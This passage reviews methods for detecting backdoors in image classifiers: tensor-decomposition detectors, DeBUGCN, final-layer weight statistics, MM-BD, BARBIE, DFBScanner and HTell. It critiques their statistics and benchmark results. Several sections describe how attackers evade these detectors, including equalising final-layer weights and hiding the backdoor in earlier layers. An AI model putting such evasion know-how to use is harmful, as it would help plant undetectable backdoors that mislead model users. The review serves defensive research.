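In every model, the features of image 2 are twice those of image 1, so A needs only one column, (1, 2). The feature patterns are (3, 4, 0) for model 1, (4, 3, 0) for model 2 and (0, 3, 4) for model 3, with strengths of 1, 2 and 2. Multiplying these numbers reproduces the original tensor. For example, the first feature of image 2 in model 2 is 2 × 2 × 4 = 16. CP could not describe this tensor with a single pattern, because the feature patterns of the three models point in different directions.

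All three feature patterns have a length of 5, since √(3² + 4²) = 5. PARAFAC2 requires this kind of regularity:

BₖᵀBₖ = M for every model k

The matrix M can be anything, but it must be the same for all models. With one pattern, M is a single number, here 25, and the constraint only fixes the pattern's length. With several patterns, M also fixes the angles between them, so the patterns can only rotate or reflect together from one model to the next.

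Without the constraint, PARAFAC2 would amount to placing all the tables side by side and factorising them as one wide table. That problem has no unique solution, because mixing the columns of A and undoing the mixing in every Bₖ leaves the product unchanged. With the constraint and enough models, the patterns are unique apart from their order and scale. According to Acar and colleagues, the following number of models K is enough for R patterns:

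K ≥ R(R + 1)(R + 2)(R + 3) / 24

This means 5 models for two patterns, 35 for four and 715 for ten, although far fewer are often enough in practice. The sign of a pattern can still flip in individual models, so two similar models may appear to have opposite patterns.

The formula in *TEN-GUARD* agrees with this definition, apart from using different letters.

### How TEN-GUARD inspects a model

Hossain and Oates describe the procedure as follows:

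1. Collect reference models known to be clean or backdoored, together with the models to inspect.
2. Feed example images to every model and record the activations of the final layer.
3. Use random projection to give every model's table the same number of columns.
4. Decompose all the tables jointly with IVA or PARAFAC2, and take the matching source from each model.
5. Calculate the correlation between these sources for every pair of models.
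6. Flag an inspected model if it correlates significantly with at least one backdoored reference model.

Random projection multiplies a layer's activations by a matrix of random numbers. If the layer produces 2,000 numbers per image and the matrix has 100 columns, the result has 100 numbers per image, and the distances between the images' activations stay roughly the same. The models can have different architectures because projection reduces all their activations to the same size. Hossain and Oates first recorded activations from several layers but kept only those from the final layer because they gave better results.

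For IVA, TEN-GUARD also uses PCA to reduce each table to ten rows, which preserve 90% of the variance. It then uses only the first source component vector, where the correlations are highest. PARAFAC2 does not need the PCA step.

The correlation r in step 5 lies between −1 and 1. In the small example, the feature patterns of models 1 and 2 have a correlation of 0.88, and those of models 1 and 3 have a correlation of −0.5. If model 1 is a known backdoored model, model 2 looks suspicious. But three features are too few to be sure, because unrelated patterns would produce a correlation at least as strong as 0.88 about 31% of the time. With 2,000 features, even a correlation as weak as 0.05 would be significant at the usual 5% level.

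Hossain and Oates expect backdoored models to correlate because backdoor activations "tend to stay in the same subspace". They cite the activation clustering paper for this, but its finding was about poisoned images inside a single network. It doesn't show that separate backdoored networks respond to images in similar ways.

The side effect that FreeEagle looks for might be a better explanation. If many models have a backdoor that turns a 0 into a 9, they may all give "9" a slightly higher score when shown an ordinary 0. In that case, the method should work best when the backdoors share the same source and target classes.

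### The ResNet-50 case

One of the test sets contained 38 TrojAI models with the ResNet-50 architecture, 22 backdoored and 16 clean. With IVA, 19 of the backdoored models had at least one significant correlation and three did not. Three of the clean models had one too. The results are therefore:

accuracy = (19 + 13) / 38 = 0.84

true-positive rate = 19 / 22 = 0.86

false-positive rate = 3 / 16 = 0.19

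The test included so few clean models that the 95% confidence interval for the false-positive rate runs from about 4% to 46%. If the rate is 19% and one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, the method would flag about 217 clean models for each backdoored one it finds.

PARAFAC2 had the same true-positive rate on these models but an accuracy of 0.87, which corresponds to two false alarms instead of three. Its advantage over IVA therefore comes from a single clean model.

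Chance matches are a serious problem for a rule that needs only one correlation. If the comparisons were independent, a clean model compared with 22 backdoored ones at the 5% level would have a 68% chance of at least one false match. Hossain and Oates therefore apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. The 38 models form 703 pairs, so the significance level for each pair would fall from 0.05 to about 0.00007.

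After this correction, chance should produce any false matches among all the pairs less than 5% of the time. Three false alarms among 16 clean models suggest that either some clean and backdoored models really have similar activations or the test is unsuitable for these data.

The second possibility is hard to rule out from the description. Hossain and Oates say they used a two-sample t-test, which normally checks whether two groups have different averages. The usual test for a correlation over n values uses a different quantity:

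t = r √((n − 2) / (1 − r²))

This may only be a mistake in the wording, but the choice matters because the test determines which models the method flags.

The role of the reference models is also unclear. In the procedure, the defender compares each inspected model with backdoored models from the training set. But the paper's correlation matrix contains only the 38 test models, and Hossain and Oates explain their verdicts by matches within this group. A defender would not know which of these models had backdoors, so they could not look for matches with the backdoored ones. The matrix's caption gives a different rule, which treats any significant correlation as a sign of a backdoor. That rule needs no labels, but it would flag two clean models for resembling each other.

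### Accuracy compared with K-Arm

Hossain and Oates trained 450 digit classifiers and 550 CIFAR-10 classifiers, half of them with a backdoor. They kept 50 of each for testing and used the rest as references. For traffic signs, they took 1,000 reference models and two sets of 100 test models from TrojAI's first round. NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge* describes the reference set as half backdoored and built from three architectures.

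The table compares the accuracy of both versions with that of K-Arm, the trigger inversion method that divides its search between promising classes. The margins are the paper's 95% confidence intervals.

| Test models | IVA | PARAFAC2 | K-Arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 0.91 | 0.92 ± 0.06 | 0.92 ± 0.06 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.85 | 0.88 ± 0.04 | 0.86 ± 0.05 |
| TrojAI ResNet-50, test set | 0.84 | 0.87 ± 0.09 | 0.86 ± 0.10 |
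| TrojAI ResNet-50, holdout set | 0.82 | 0.87 ± 0.10 | 0.87 ± 0.10 |
| TrojAI DenseNet-121, test set | 0.79 | 0.85 ± 0.11 | 0.83 ± 0.12 |
| TrojAI DenseNet-121, holdout set | 0.79 | 0.83 ± 0.11 | 0.83 ± 0.12 |
| TrojAI Inception-v3, test set | 0.78 | 0.81, or 0.83 ± 0.10 | 0.81 ± 0.11 |
| TrojAI Inception-v3, holdout set | 0.80 | 0.83 ± 0.11 | 0.83 ± 0.11 |

PARAFAC2 and K-Arm have the same accuracy on four of the eight sets. On the others, PARAFAC2 is ahead by one or two percentage points, well within the stated intervals. For the first Inception-v3 set, the paper gives PARAFAC2's accuracy as 0.81 in one table and 0.83 in another, and the lower figure would make the two methods tie. In the set of 38 ResNet-50 models, a single model changes accuracy by 2.6 points, more than the reported lead of one point.

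Some of the intervals are also too narrow. Hossain and Oates calculate them as:

1.96 √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy) / n)

For an accuracy of 0.88 on 50 CIFAR-10 models, this gives ±0.09, not ±0.04. They also cite PARAFAC2's narrower intervals as a sign that it is more robust. But an interval's width depends only on the accuracy and the number of models, so it adds no evidence.

The other competing methods did worse. On the TrojAI models, Neural Cleanse had a ROC-AUC of 0.72 to 0.77 and ABS had 0.73 to 0.78. Activation clustering had only 0.55 to 0.60, slightly better than guessing, which is unsurprising if none of the example images were poisoned.

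PARAFAC2 beat IVA on every set, by one to six points. Hossain and Oates attribute this to PARAFAC2's unique solution and lack of statistical assumptions. Uniqueness can't be the whole explanation, because Acar and colleagues, who include Hossain, describe broad conditions under which IVA's solution is also unique. In their simulations, IVA was as accurate as PARAFAC2 when IVA's assumptions held, and more accurate when the row patterns differed between tables, which PARAFAC2 does not allow. But IVA was sensitive to sample size, and they cite earlier work in which it did worse as the number of tables grew. IVA could have the same problem in a joint analysis of hundreds of models.

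### Speed

Hossain and Oates make a stronger case for speed than for accuracy. PARAFAC2 took 178 to 241 seconds to classify the models in a data set, while K-Arm took 1,463 to 2,235 seconds, roughly eight to ten times as long. IVA was the fastest of the three, at 161 to 213 seconds.

These decision times exclude the time needed to train the reference models. Hossain and Oates had to train 400 digit classifiers and 500 CIFAR-10 classifiers before they could inspect a suspicious model.

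The defender also has to rerun the decomposition to add a model, because IVA and PARAFAC2 analyse all the tables jointly. The sources they find depend on the whole collection, so adding one model could change the verdict on another. Hossain and Oates do not test how stable the verdicts are.

### What the defender needs

TEN-GUARD needs example images as well as labelled reference models, so it is not data-free. TrojAI supplied both. According to NIST's *image classification jun2020*, each model came with 100 example images from each of its five classes, drawn from the same distribution as the training data but not used in training. A platform that receives only a model's weights does not have these images.

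The paper doesn't state how many images the method used, how many columns remained after random projection, or how many patterns PARAFAC2 estimated. Another team would have to guess these numbers to repeat the experiments.

A deeper problem is that the columns correspond to hidden neurons, which have no fixed order from one model to the next. This was already a problem for the linear weight classifier. Correlating column by column makes sense in brain imaging, where IVA is common, because a column stands for the same place in the brain in every scan. In the small example, model 3 is model 2 with the first and third features swapped, and the swap changes the correlation with model 1 from 0.88 to −0.5.

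Random projection does not solve this, because it mixes the neurons without putting them into a common order. The problem would be smaller if the activations were logits and the classes had the same order in every model. The paper refers to "final fully connected layer activations", which suggests logits, but does not explain how these activations become the columns of each table.

Hossain and Oates also claim that their method makes no assumptions about the nature of the trigger. The calculation doesn't specify a patch or a filter, but the method, like MNTD, depends on how closely its reference models resemble an attacker's.

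The experiments hardly test this. In the digit models, every backdoor in both the reference and test sets used a white 4 × 4 patch in the lower right corner to turn a 0 into a 9. The CIFAR-10 models also used a white patch in both sets. The TrojAI triggers varied in size, colour and position, but NIST produced the reference and test models with the same tools. A stronger test would use reference models with patches and test models with blended patterns, or change the target class, as Xu and colleagues did in some of their tests of MNTD.

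Hossain and Oates also did not test the method against an attacker who knows it and trains a backdoored model to behave more like a clean one. Their results therefore apply only to attackers who make no effort to avoid this kind of detection.

In a separate analysis, they used k-means to sort the models into two clusters without labels, based on the strength of the first two patterns in each model. For PARAFAC2, the mean silhouette score was between 0.75 and 0.84, where 1 would mean the clusters are perfectly separate. In the ResNet-50 set, the backdoored models formed a dense cluster and the clean ones a looser one.

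If this worked in general, a defender would not need labelled reference models. But a silhouette score measures how distinct the clusters are, not whether they correspond to clean and backdoored models. On a platform where one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, k-means would probably split the clean models instead, for example by training method.

### Weights instead of activations

In *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization*, Hossain and Oates (2022) had already avoided the need for images by applying IVA to the weights of models instead of their activations. They used random projection to reduce each layer's weights to 2,000 numbers, so a network with six layers became a table with six rows and 2,000 columns. After PCA and IVA, they trained a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to tell clean models from backdoored ones.

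This version had a ROC-AUC of 0.91 on digit classifiers and 0.89 on object detectors from TrojAI. For the object detectors, it used only the last 30 layers. Leaving out PCA made the results much worse, which they attribute to noise in the weights.

Hossain and Oates (2024), in *Advancing Security in AI Systems*, then combined IVA with PARAFAC2 and multiset canonical correlation analysis (MCCA). MCCA resembles IVA but considers only correlations, not more complicated forms of dependence. The random forest received 12 sources for each digit model and 46 for each TrojAI image classifier. The results were better than in 2022:

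| Models | Reference models | Test models | ROC-AUC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifiers | 400 | 50 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| TrojAI image classifiers | 1,000 | 100 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| TrojAI object detectors | 144 | 144 | 0.97 | 0.96 |

On the same 100 TrojAI image classifiers, TEN-GUARD had an accuracy of 0.81 to 0.87, depending on the architecture. The weight-based method used 30 layers instead of one, and it trained a classifier instead of looking for a single significant correlation. Either change could explain much of the improvement, so these results don't establish that weights are more useful than activations for detecting backdoors.

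PARAFAC2 was the best of the three decompositions when Hossain and Oates used each one alone. They suggest this is partly because it doesn't need PCA and so avoids losing information.

The method did not transfer well between kinds of model. A random forest trained on digit classifiers had a ROC-AUC of only 0.66 on TrojAI models. One trained on TrojAI models scored 0.75 on digit classifiers. Hossain and Oates describe that result as excelling, although training on digit classifiers gave 0.98. Training on both kinds gave 0.98 for digit classifiers and 0.94 for TrojAI models. A defender therefore needs reference models similar to the ones they want to inspect, even though the method requires no images.

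The same paper casts some doubt on the comparisons in *TEN-GUARD*. Both papers used 450 digit models with identical average accuracy and attack success rates, so they were probably the same models. The reported times for Neural Cleanse, ABS, Universal Litmus Patterns and activation clustering are also identical. But K-Arm took 541 seconds in this paper and 1,463 in *TEN-GUARD*. With the shorter time, PARAFAC2 would be about three times as fast as K-Arm on digits, rather than eight. The accuracy of Neural Cleanse is 0.77 in this paper and 0.84 in *TEN-GUARD*. Neither paper explains these differences.

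### The order of the neurons

Neuron order is also a problem for methods that work with weights. The linear classifier in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) reduces this problem by sorting the weights.

Vartak, Hossain and Oates (2025), in *DeBUGCN*, object that tensor decomposition loses information about how data flow through the network, and propose representing the network as a graph instead. Each neuron at either end of the final layer becomes a node, and each weight becomes a connection between two nodes. They describe each node by simple statistics, such as the average, smallest and largest weight of its connections. A graph convolutional network then combines the information from connected nodes and classifies the whole graph as clean or backdoored. The result should not depend on how the nodes are numbered.

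To test this, Vartak and colleagues swapped 1,000 randomly chosen pairs of neurons in each digit classifier, together with their connections. Accuracy was 94%, compared with 98% on the original models. If the method did not depend on neuron order at all, the swaps alone should have had no effect. But the two figures come from versions with different node statistics, so the swaps may not have caused the gap.

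DeBUGCN was 98% to 99.9% accurate on digit and CIFAR-10 classifiers. All the backdoors in these models used a small patch of the same size to redirect a single class. The patch's position was fixed in some models and varied in others. On more varied TrojAI models, accuracy was 85%. These figures are somewhat inflated because Vartak and colleagues tried many combinations of node statistics and layers and reported the one with the best test accuracy for each data set.

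They also compared DeBUGCN with a tensor method by Hossain and Oates that they describe as purely weight-based. DeBUGCN did better on every data set, so the tensor method must have scored below 85% on these TrojAI models. In *Advancing Security in AI Systems*, the weight-based tensor method was 96% accurate on TrojAI image classifiers. The two tests divided the models differently, and the later one left out the Inception-v3 architecture. Still, a drop of more than ten points suggests that the earlier result depended heavily on the test setup.

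This comparison is the closest thing to a replication of the tensor methods, but both of their inventors took part in it, and no independent team appears to have published one. Vartak and colleagues also say that an attack designed for a particular defence, including their own, will almost always defeat it.

Hossain's doctoral dissertation, *Trojan Attack Detection in Deep Neural Networks* (2024), also presents a detector that needs no reference models. It trains a student network to imitate the suspicious model, the teacher, and then looks for outliers. Hossain tested it on digit, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models with different triggers, and on ResNet models from Hugging Face. Neural Cleanse and ABS had been inspecting models one at a time since 2019, although Hossain calls detecting backdoors in a single model unprecedented. Working without reference models is still an important change in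 his own line of work, because the tensor methods can judge a model only by comparing it with others.

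## 2021 to 2026: data-free checks of the final layers

Hidden neurons have no fixed order, but each row of the final weight matrix belongs to a particular class. A defender can therefore compare the rows of a single model without any images. Fields, Samragh and colleagues made this comparison in *Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) and found that the target class usually has an abnormally high average weight.

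### How the target class wins

A trigger shifts the features that reach the final layer from f to f + d. With weights w and biases b, the target class t then beats another class j if:

(wₜ − wⱼ) · f + (wₜ − wⱼ) · d + (bₜ − bⱼ) > 0

On a clean image of class j, the first and last terms have a negative sum because the network classifies the image as j. The middle term has to outweigh them. Its main part is wₜ · d, which equals ‖wₜ‖ ‖d‖ cos φ, where φ is the angle between the two vectors. For a given shift d, training can increase this product by making wₜ longer or turning it towards d. Training can also raise the target's bias, so that a smaller middle term is enough.

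Suppose a network has two classes, "stop" and "speed limit", and three features, which respond to the shape of a stop sign, digits and a yellow square. The weights for "stop" are (1, 0, 0) with a bias of 0. A clean stop sign has the features (4, 1, 0), so its logit for "stop" is 4. The trigger changes only the third feature, so this logit stays at 4.

| Final layer | Weights for "speed limit" | Bias | Shift d | "Speed limit" logit, clean | "Speed limit" logit, triggered |
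|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | (0, 1, 0) | 0 | (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| Longer weight vector | (0, 1, 2) | 0 | (0, 0, 2) | 1 | 5 |
| Same length, better aligned | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 0 | (0, 0, 5) | 0.6 | 4.6 |
| Higher bias and some extra weight | (0, 1, 1) | 1.5 | (0, 0, 2) | 2.5 | 4.5 |

In the last three rows, the "speed limit" logit exceeds 4 only when the trigger is present. Raising the bias alone could not achieve this. With the original weights and a bias of 3.5, the logit would be 4.5 on the clean stop sign too, and the network would misread every such sign.

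The average weight for "speed limit" is 0.33 without a backdoor and 1, 0.47 or 0.67 with one. Fields and colleagues explain why training on poisoned images should raise this average. Each training step adds a multiple of an example's features to the row of weights for its labelled class and subtracts multiples from the other rows. Features are never negative after a ReLU, so every addition raises a row's average and every subtraction lowers it. The target's row gains from images of its own class, as any row does, and also from poisoned images of all the other classes.

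This argument assumes a class-agnostic backdoor. Reese and colleagues also describe the pattern only for triggers that work on any input.

### Testing the average weight

To decide whether the highest average is an outlier, Fields and colleagues use Dixon's Q test, which was designed for small samples:

Q = (highest − second highest) / (highest − lowest)

If seven classes have averages ranging from 0.010 to 0.015 and the eighth has 0.030, Q is 0.015/0.020, or 0.75. With eight classes, a Q above 0.468 indicates an outlier at 90% confidence. The defender can look this threshold up in a published table and needs no reference models.

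They tested the method on 174 backdoored and 502 clean TrojAI models. With a threshold of 0.38, it missed 2% of the backdoors triggered by coloured polygons and flagged 3.8% of the clean models. Backdoors triggered by photo filters were harder to detect. The paper's text gives a miss rate of 2% at a false-positive rate of 9%, but its table gives a miss rate of 16.3%. The higher figure must be closer to the truth if the table's other entries are right, because the method still missed 4.7% at a much more lenient threshold, which flagged 44.6% of clean models.

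On German traffic signs, the test separated 40 backdoored models from 20 clean ones without error. The target class's row stood out whether the class had 210 or 2,250 training images, so the number of images alone did not explain the pattern.

The test failed on a network that estimates people's ages. The attack had raised the target's average weight, but that average started unusually low and still wasn't the highest afterward. A defender who has only the finished model can't see how much the weights have changed.

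An attacker who knew about the test and controlled the training could also bring the target's average close to the others. This reduced accuracy from 97.6% to 95.8% and the attack success rate from 99.1% to 98.3%. It also left many of the target's weights at almost the same small negative value, which was easy to see in a plot, but a defender would have to check for that separately.

### MM-BD: the largest possible margin

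Two classes can have equally high average weights but respond very differently to the features that real inputs produce. Wang, Xiang and colleagues (2022), in *MM-BD*, therefore measure the logits that the whole network can produce. The margin of a class is its logit minus the highest logit of any other class. For each class c, they search for the image with the largest margin:

r_c = maxₓ [z_c(x) − max_{k≠c} z_k(x)]

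The search starts from 30 images of random noise, adjusts their pixels step by step, and keeps the best result. It places no limit on the size or shape of the pattern, so the defender does not have to guess what kind of trigger the attacker used.

The target class should have the largest margin because a trigger usually looks much the same in all poisoned images, whereas real images of a class such as birds vary in species, pose and lighting. Wang and colleagues argue that the network overfits to the repeated pattern, which raises the target's logit and lowers the other classes' logits.

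They illustrate this with a linear network that classifies every training image by a margin of at least τ. If τ is 3, the network scores "stop" at least 3 higher than "speed limit" on a clean stop sign, and "speed limit" at least 3 higher than "stop" once the trigger is added. The trigger must therefore change the difference between the two scores by at least 6, or 2τ. This sets a minimum for the target class but no maximum for other classes, so it doesn't prove that the target will stand out.

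The defender fits a gamma distribution, a curve for positive quantities, to all the margins except the largest. If H is the share of this distribution below the largest margin and K is the number of classes, then:

p = 1 − H^(K−1)

The test flags the model if p is below 0.05. With ten classes, a margin higher than 99% of the distribution gives a p of 0.086, so the model passes. A margin higher than 99.9% of the distribution gives a p of 0.009, so the model is flagged.

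In the MM-BD paper's own tests on CIFAR-10, the method found the correct target in 90% to 100% of class-agnostic backdoored models and 77% to 90% of those with a single source class. It took 27 seconds per model, compared with 308 for Neural Cleanse. On TinyImageNet, MM-BD took about eight minutes and Neural Cleanse about three hours.

The false-positive rate on CIFAR-10 was 13%, although the threshold was meant to give 5%. Wang and colleagues attribute this to estimating what is normal from only nine margins. Clean models trained on very unequal numbers of images per class can also cause false alarms.

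MM-BD's detection rate also depended on the strength of the backdoor. In a clean-label attack, it detected one of ten models at an attack success rate of 11% and all ten at 94%. In an all-to-all backdoor, every class is a target, so there are no normal margins for comparison and the defender needs a threshold from other models.

An attacker with full control of training could produce a model that passed the test with a p-value of 0.34. Its backdoor still worked 96% of the time, and its accuracy was 88.8%, compared with about 91% for ordinary backdoored models.

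### BARBIE: competition between classes

Like FreeEagle, BARBIE, by Zhang and colleagues, works on the later layers and uses made-up features. For every class, it generates one set that imitates the normal features of a clean model and another meant to bring out the abnormal features of a backdoored one. It then computes a relative competition score, which measures how strongly a class's features dominate the model's output.

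The defender summarises these scores in several indicators and compares them with the range found in clean models. Zhang and colleagues designed the score to catch attackers who deliberately make the features of triggered and clean images similar, which defeats methods based on the distance between the two groups. BARBIE determines whether a model is backdoored but does not identify the target class.

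### DFBScanner: many statistics and a clean profile

*Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, from May 2026, returns to the parameters of the final layer. Its method, DFBScanner, combines several statistics because the average weight does not reveal every backdoor. In a ResNet-18 network with a blended trigger, for example, the target's weights were not unusually high on average, but its bias was the highest of any class. The method works as follows:

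1. For each class, calculate statistics such as the average, spread and length of its weights, its bias, and how much its weight vector points in the same direction as those of other classes. With variants that measure how far a class deviates from the rest, there are 62 indicators.
2. Average a selection of these indicators to give each class one score.
3. Compare the model's list of scores with the average list from clean models.
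4. Flag the model if the two lists are too different, and name the class with the highest score as the target.

The comparison uses cosine similarity, which is 1 minus the cosine distance used in the mystery shopping test. If the clean profile is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the model's scores are (0.3, 0.3, 0.9, 0.3), the similarity is about 0.87, and the third class is the suspected target. Two clean models with the same profile would have a similarity of 1.

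A clean profile accounts for classes whose weights are unusual for harmless reasons, such as having many more training images. But the comparison matches scores by position, so it works only if the clean models have the same classes in the same order. A platform can't use a profile from traffic-sign models to check a model that recognises animals.

DFBScanner's reported true-positive rate of 97.17% and false-positive rate of 0.95% come from a subset of 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models, where it wrongly flagged two clean models. On the full main benchmark of 4,320 backdoored and 382 clean models, the rates were 97.22% and 4.19%, and it wrongly flagged 16 clean models. At the full benchmark's rates, if one model in 1,000 has a backdoor, DFBScanner would flag about 43 clean models for each backdoored one it finds.

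### HTell: random features as a test

*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, also from May 2026, presents HTell, which examines how the head (usually one or more fully connected layers) behaves instead of examining its parameters. Planting a backdoor tends to enlarge the range of features that the head assigns to the target class, so the head should assign random features to that class more often.

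The defender sends N random vectors, called probes, into the head and calculates the average posterior of each class:

rᵢ = (1/N) Σₙ pₙᵢ

Here pₙᵢ is the posterior of class i for probe n. If the highest class average exceeds a threshold, the defender flags the model and names that class as the target. For one type of network, HTell uses the square root of the summed squares of the posteriors instead of their average.

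The probes have to resemble the features that the head normally receives. If the features can't be negative, HTell draws each number uniformly at random between 0 and 1. Otherwise, it usually draws them from a normal distribution centered on zero.

For a head with a single layer, this has a close connection to the average-weight test. If the probe's numbers lie evenly between 0 and 1, each has a mean of ½, and the expected logit of class i is:

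½ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ + bᵢ

In the road-sign example with the longer weight vector, a probe of (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) gives "speed limit" a logit of 1.5 and "stop" a logit of 0.5, so the posterior of "speed limit" is 73%. Without the backdoor, both logits are 0.5 and both posteriors are 50%. When the probes are centred on zero, the expected logit equals the bias because positive and negative values cancel out. A longer weight vector then makes the logit vary more from one probe to the next.

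HTell detected 99.03% of 4,850 backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of 426 clean ones. The paper's total of more than 6,000 backdoored models includes those used for additional tests.

### Retests on the same kinds of model

Both papers retested earlier detectors on a smaller benchmark, with thresholds tuned for each data set and type of network. The first two columns of results come from *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, which used 1,200 backdoored and 210 clean models. The next two come from *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, which used 1,350 backdoored and 232 clean models. The times in the last column come from the first paper, except for HTell.

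| Method | True positives, first set | False positives, first set | True positives, second set | False positives, second set | Average time per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average-weight test | 64.1% | 11.4% | 57.8% | 15.5% | 0.23 ms |
| FreeEagle | 37.9% | 12.4% | 35.0% | 12.5% | 10 minutes |
| MM-BD | 38.7% | 21.4% | 35.1% | 19.4% | 8 minutes |
| BARBIE | 87.9% | 59.1% | 87.9% | 59.1% | 1.7 hours |
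| DFBScanner | 97.2% | 1.0% | not tested | not tested | 1.06 ms |
| HTell | not tested | not tested | 99.0% | 1.7% | 12.34 ms |

FreeEagle did best on traffic signs, where it found 46% of the backdoored models in the first set with 10% false alarms. On CIFAR-10, it found 27% with 18% false alarms, which is only slightly better than flagging models at random. Fu and colleagues had reported much higher detection rates, but tested fewer types of trigger and network.

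The average-weight test's results depended heavily on the architecture. It found every backdoor in GoogLeNet traffic-sign models without a false alarm. But in an experiment with different patch triggers, it found none of the 72 backdoors in PreActResNet-18, a variant of ResNet whose features can be negative. This fits the derivation, because adding features raises a row's average only if those features are mostly positive.

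MM-BD's rate of 39% is far below the rates in its original paper, which used one architecture per data set. BARBIE found most of the backdoored models, but it also flagged more than half of the clean ones. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* suggests that clean models trained from different random starting weights varied more than BARBIE allows for.

Some of the comparison figures are doubtful. Both papers report the same rates for BARBIE, although their sets of models differ in size. On CIFAR-10, both report a true-positive rate of 86.19%. That is 181 of the second paper's 210 models, but no whole number of the first paper's 180 models gives that rate. The first paper's BARBIE results therefore probably come from the second paper's models.

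Two papers report different detection rates for FreeEagle and MM-BD, although both tested them on 280 backdoored and 44 clean TinyImageNet models. FreeEagle found 24% of the backdoors in one paper and 16% in the other, with the same false-positive rate. MM-BD found 34% in the first paper and 20% in the second. Neither paper explains the difference.

BARBIE did worse in an outside test. *Checkerboard* (2026), a paper about a clean-label attack, ran BARBIE's official code on 200 clean and 20 backdoored CIFAR-10 models. Over five runs, BARBIE detected an average of 2% of the backdoored models and flagged 7.3% of the clean ones. The target class's score averaged about 0.51, within the normal range for clean models. This attack poisons little data and leaves the labels correct, so it may not make the target class dominant enough for BARBIE to detect.

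In the HTell paper, by contrast, BARBIE detected 85 of 88 models backdoored with four other clean-label attacks, but also flagged 9 of 30 clean models. The two tests used different attacks, and BARBIE's threshold was evidently too strict in one and too lenient in the other. A defender could not predict from either result how BARBIE would perform on an unfamiliar set of models.

### Where the new methods do worse

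DFBScanner found 96% to 100% of the backdoors in four of the six architectures tested on CIFAR-10, but 80% in VGG-16 and 66% in a small network with six convolutional layers. In a separate test with different patches, it found 8 of 32 backdoors in the small network, while MM-BD found 14. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* attributes the weakness to these networks having several fully connected layers, which spread the anomaly so that less of it appears in the last layer. On traffic signs, which have more classes, DFBScanner found 98.6% of the backdoors in the same small architecture.

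HTell's detection rate depends on the choice of probes. In EfficientNet, it found 97% of the backdoors when the probes were made of numbers drawn from a normal distribution, but only 63% when the numbers were spread evenly between 0 and 1. For ResNet-18, the even spread worked better, finding 99% compared with 81%. The designers provide rules for choosing probes, but they had to make an exception for SqueezeNet, so a new architecture could need its own tests.

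Backdoors were slightly harder to detect when less of the training data was poisoned. In a test with patch triggers on three sizes of ResNet, HTell found all 48 backdoors when 10% of the data was poisoned and 43 when 1% was. The average-weight test found 43 at 10% and 32 at 1%.

HTell's usual rule does not work for all-to-all backdoors or clean-label attacks, which may not produce one clear peak. A variant compares a model's average posteriors with those of clean models, as DFBScanner does with its scores, but does not identify the target class. It detected 693 of 700 all-to-all backdoors, with 8 false alarms among 210 clean models, and 86 of 88 clean-label backdoors, with 3 false alarms among 30 clean models.

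Both methods did especially well when an attacker had edited the weights of a finished model. They found all 64 backdoors planted by one such attack, which takes about 11 milliseconds, and flagged no clean models. Of 40 backdoors from attacks that change a few bits in memory, they found 40 and 39 respectively. These memory attacks usually alter the final layer, which both methods examine.

DFBScanner takes about 1 millisecond and HTell about 13, but DFBScanner's time excludes loading the model. A platform has to load the model before running either check, so the difference is unlikely to matter in practice. Both are fast enough to check every upload.

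### How the thresholds were set

Like FreeEagle, DFBScanner and HTell need reference models to establish what is normal. DFBScanner's designers used 160 clean and 864 backdoored models to choose its indicators, threshold and clean profile, separately for each data set and architecture. HTell's designers used slightly more than half as many models to choose its probes, statistic and threshold.

The reference models contained the same attacks as the test models, which could have inflated the results. To test for this, DFBScanner was also set up without a randomly chosen half of the attacks. On the full benchmark, its true-positive rate fell from 90.2% to 88.2% on CIFAR-10 and from 98.2% to 96.8% on TinyImageNet, and hardly changed on traffic signs. DFBScanner can therefore recognise attacks it was not set up for, at least when the architecture and task are familiar.

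Detection also worked well without careful selection of indicators. Using all 62 gave a true-positive rate of 95.9% and a false-positive rate of 4.2% on the smaller benchmark. Selecting indicators for each architecture mainly lowered the false-positive rate.

Another test used no separate reference models. Instead, the defender searched a collection of mostly clean models for those whose scores differed most from the rest. With three backdoored models for each combination of architecture and data set, DFBScanner found 51 of 54 and flagged none of the 382 clean models. This is closer to a platform's situation, but it still requires a group of similar models. Each group in the test had 11 to 25 clean models with the same architecture and task.

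All of these results come from two papers led by Yinbo Yu, which share six of their seven authors. Most of the models in both benchmarks were trained with the same software, usually with the same share of poisoned data. No outside team appears to have tested either detector yet. FreeEagle, MM-BD and BARBIE all did much worse once other researchers chose the models, which is a reason for caution here.

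### When the backdoor acts earlier

A backdoor can leave the final layer unchanged, contrary to the derivation's assumption, if the earlier layers turn the trigger into ordinary features of the target class. In the road-sign example, a shift of (−4, 4, 0) would change the features of a stop sign from (4, 1, 0) to (0, 5, 0). The unchanged final layer would then give "speed limit" a logit of 5 and "stop" a logit of 0.

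The final layer's weights and biases are those of a clean network, so no statistic of them can reveal such a backdoor. Random probes cannot reveal it either if they are fed in after the layers that contain it. MM-BD searches for whole images, so it does run those layers, but the target class's margin may not be unusual if the trigger only imitates ordinary features.

Both papers tested models whose final layer came from a clean network and whose earlier layers contained the backdoor. They also tested a weaker form of evasion, in which the final layer could change but the target class's parameters had to stay close to those of other classes.

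| Detector and data set | True positives, final layer kept similar across classes | True positives, final layer from a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| DFBScanner, CIFAR-10 | 65.0% | 11.7% |
| DFBScanner, GTSRB | 56.7% | 2.5% |
| HTell, CIFAR-10 | 53.6% | 10.7% |
| HTell, GTSRB | 38.6% | 5.0% |

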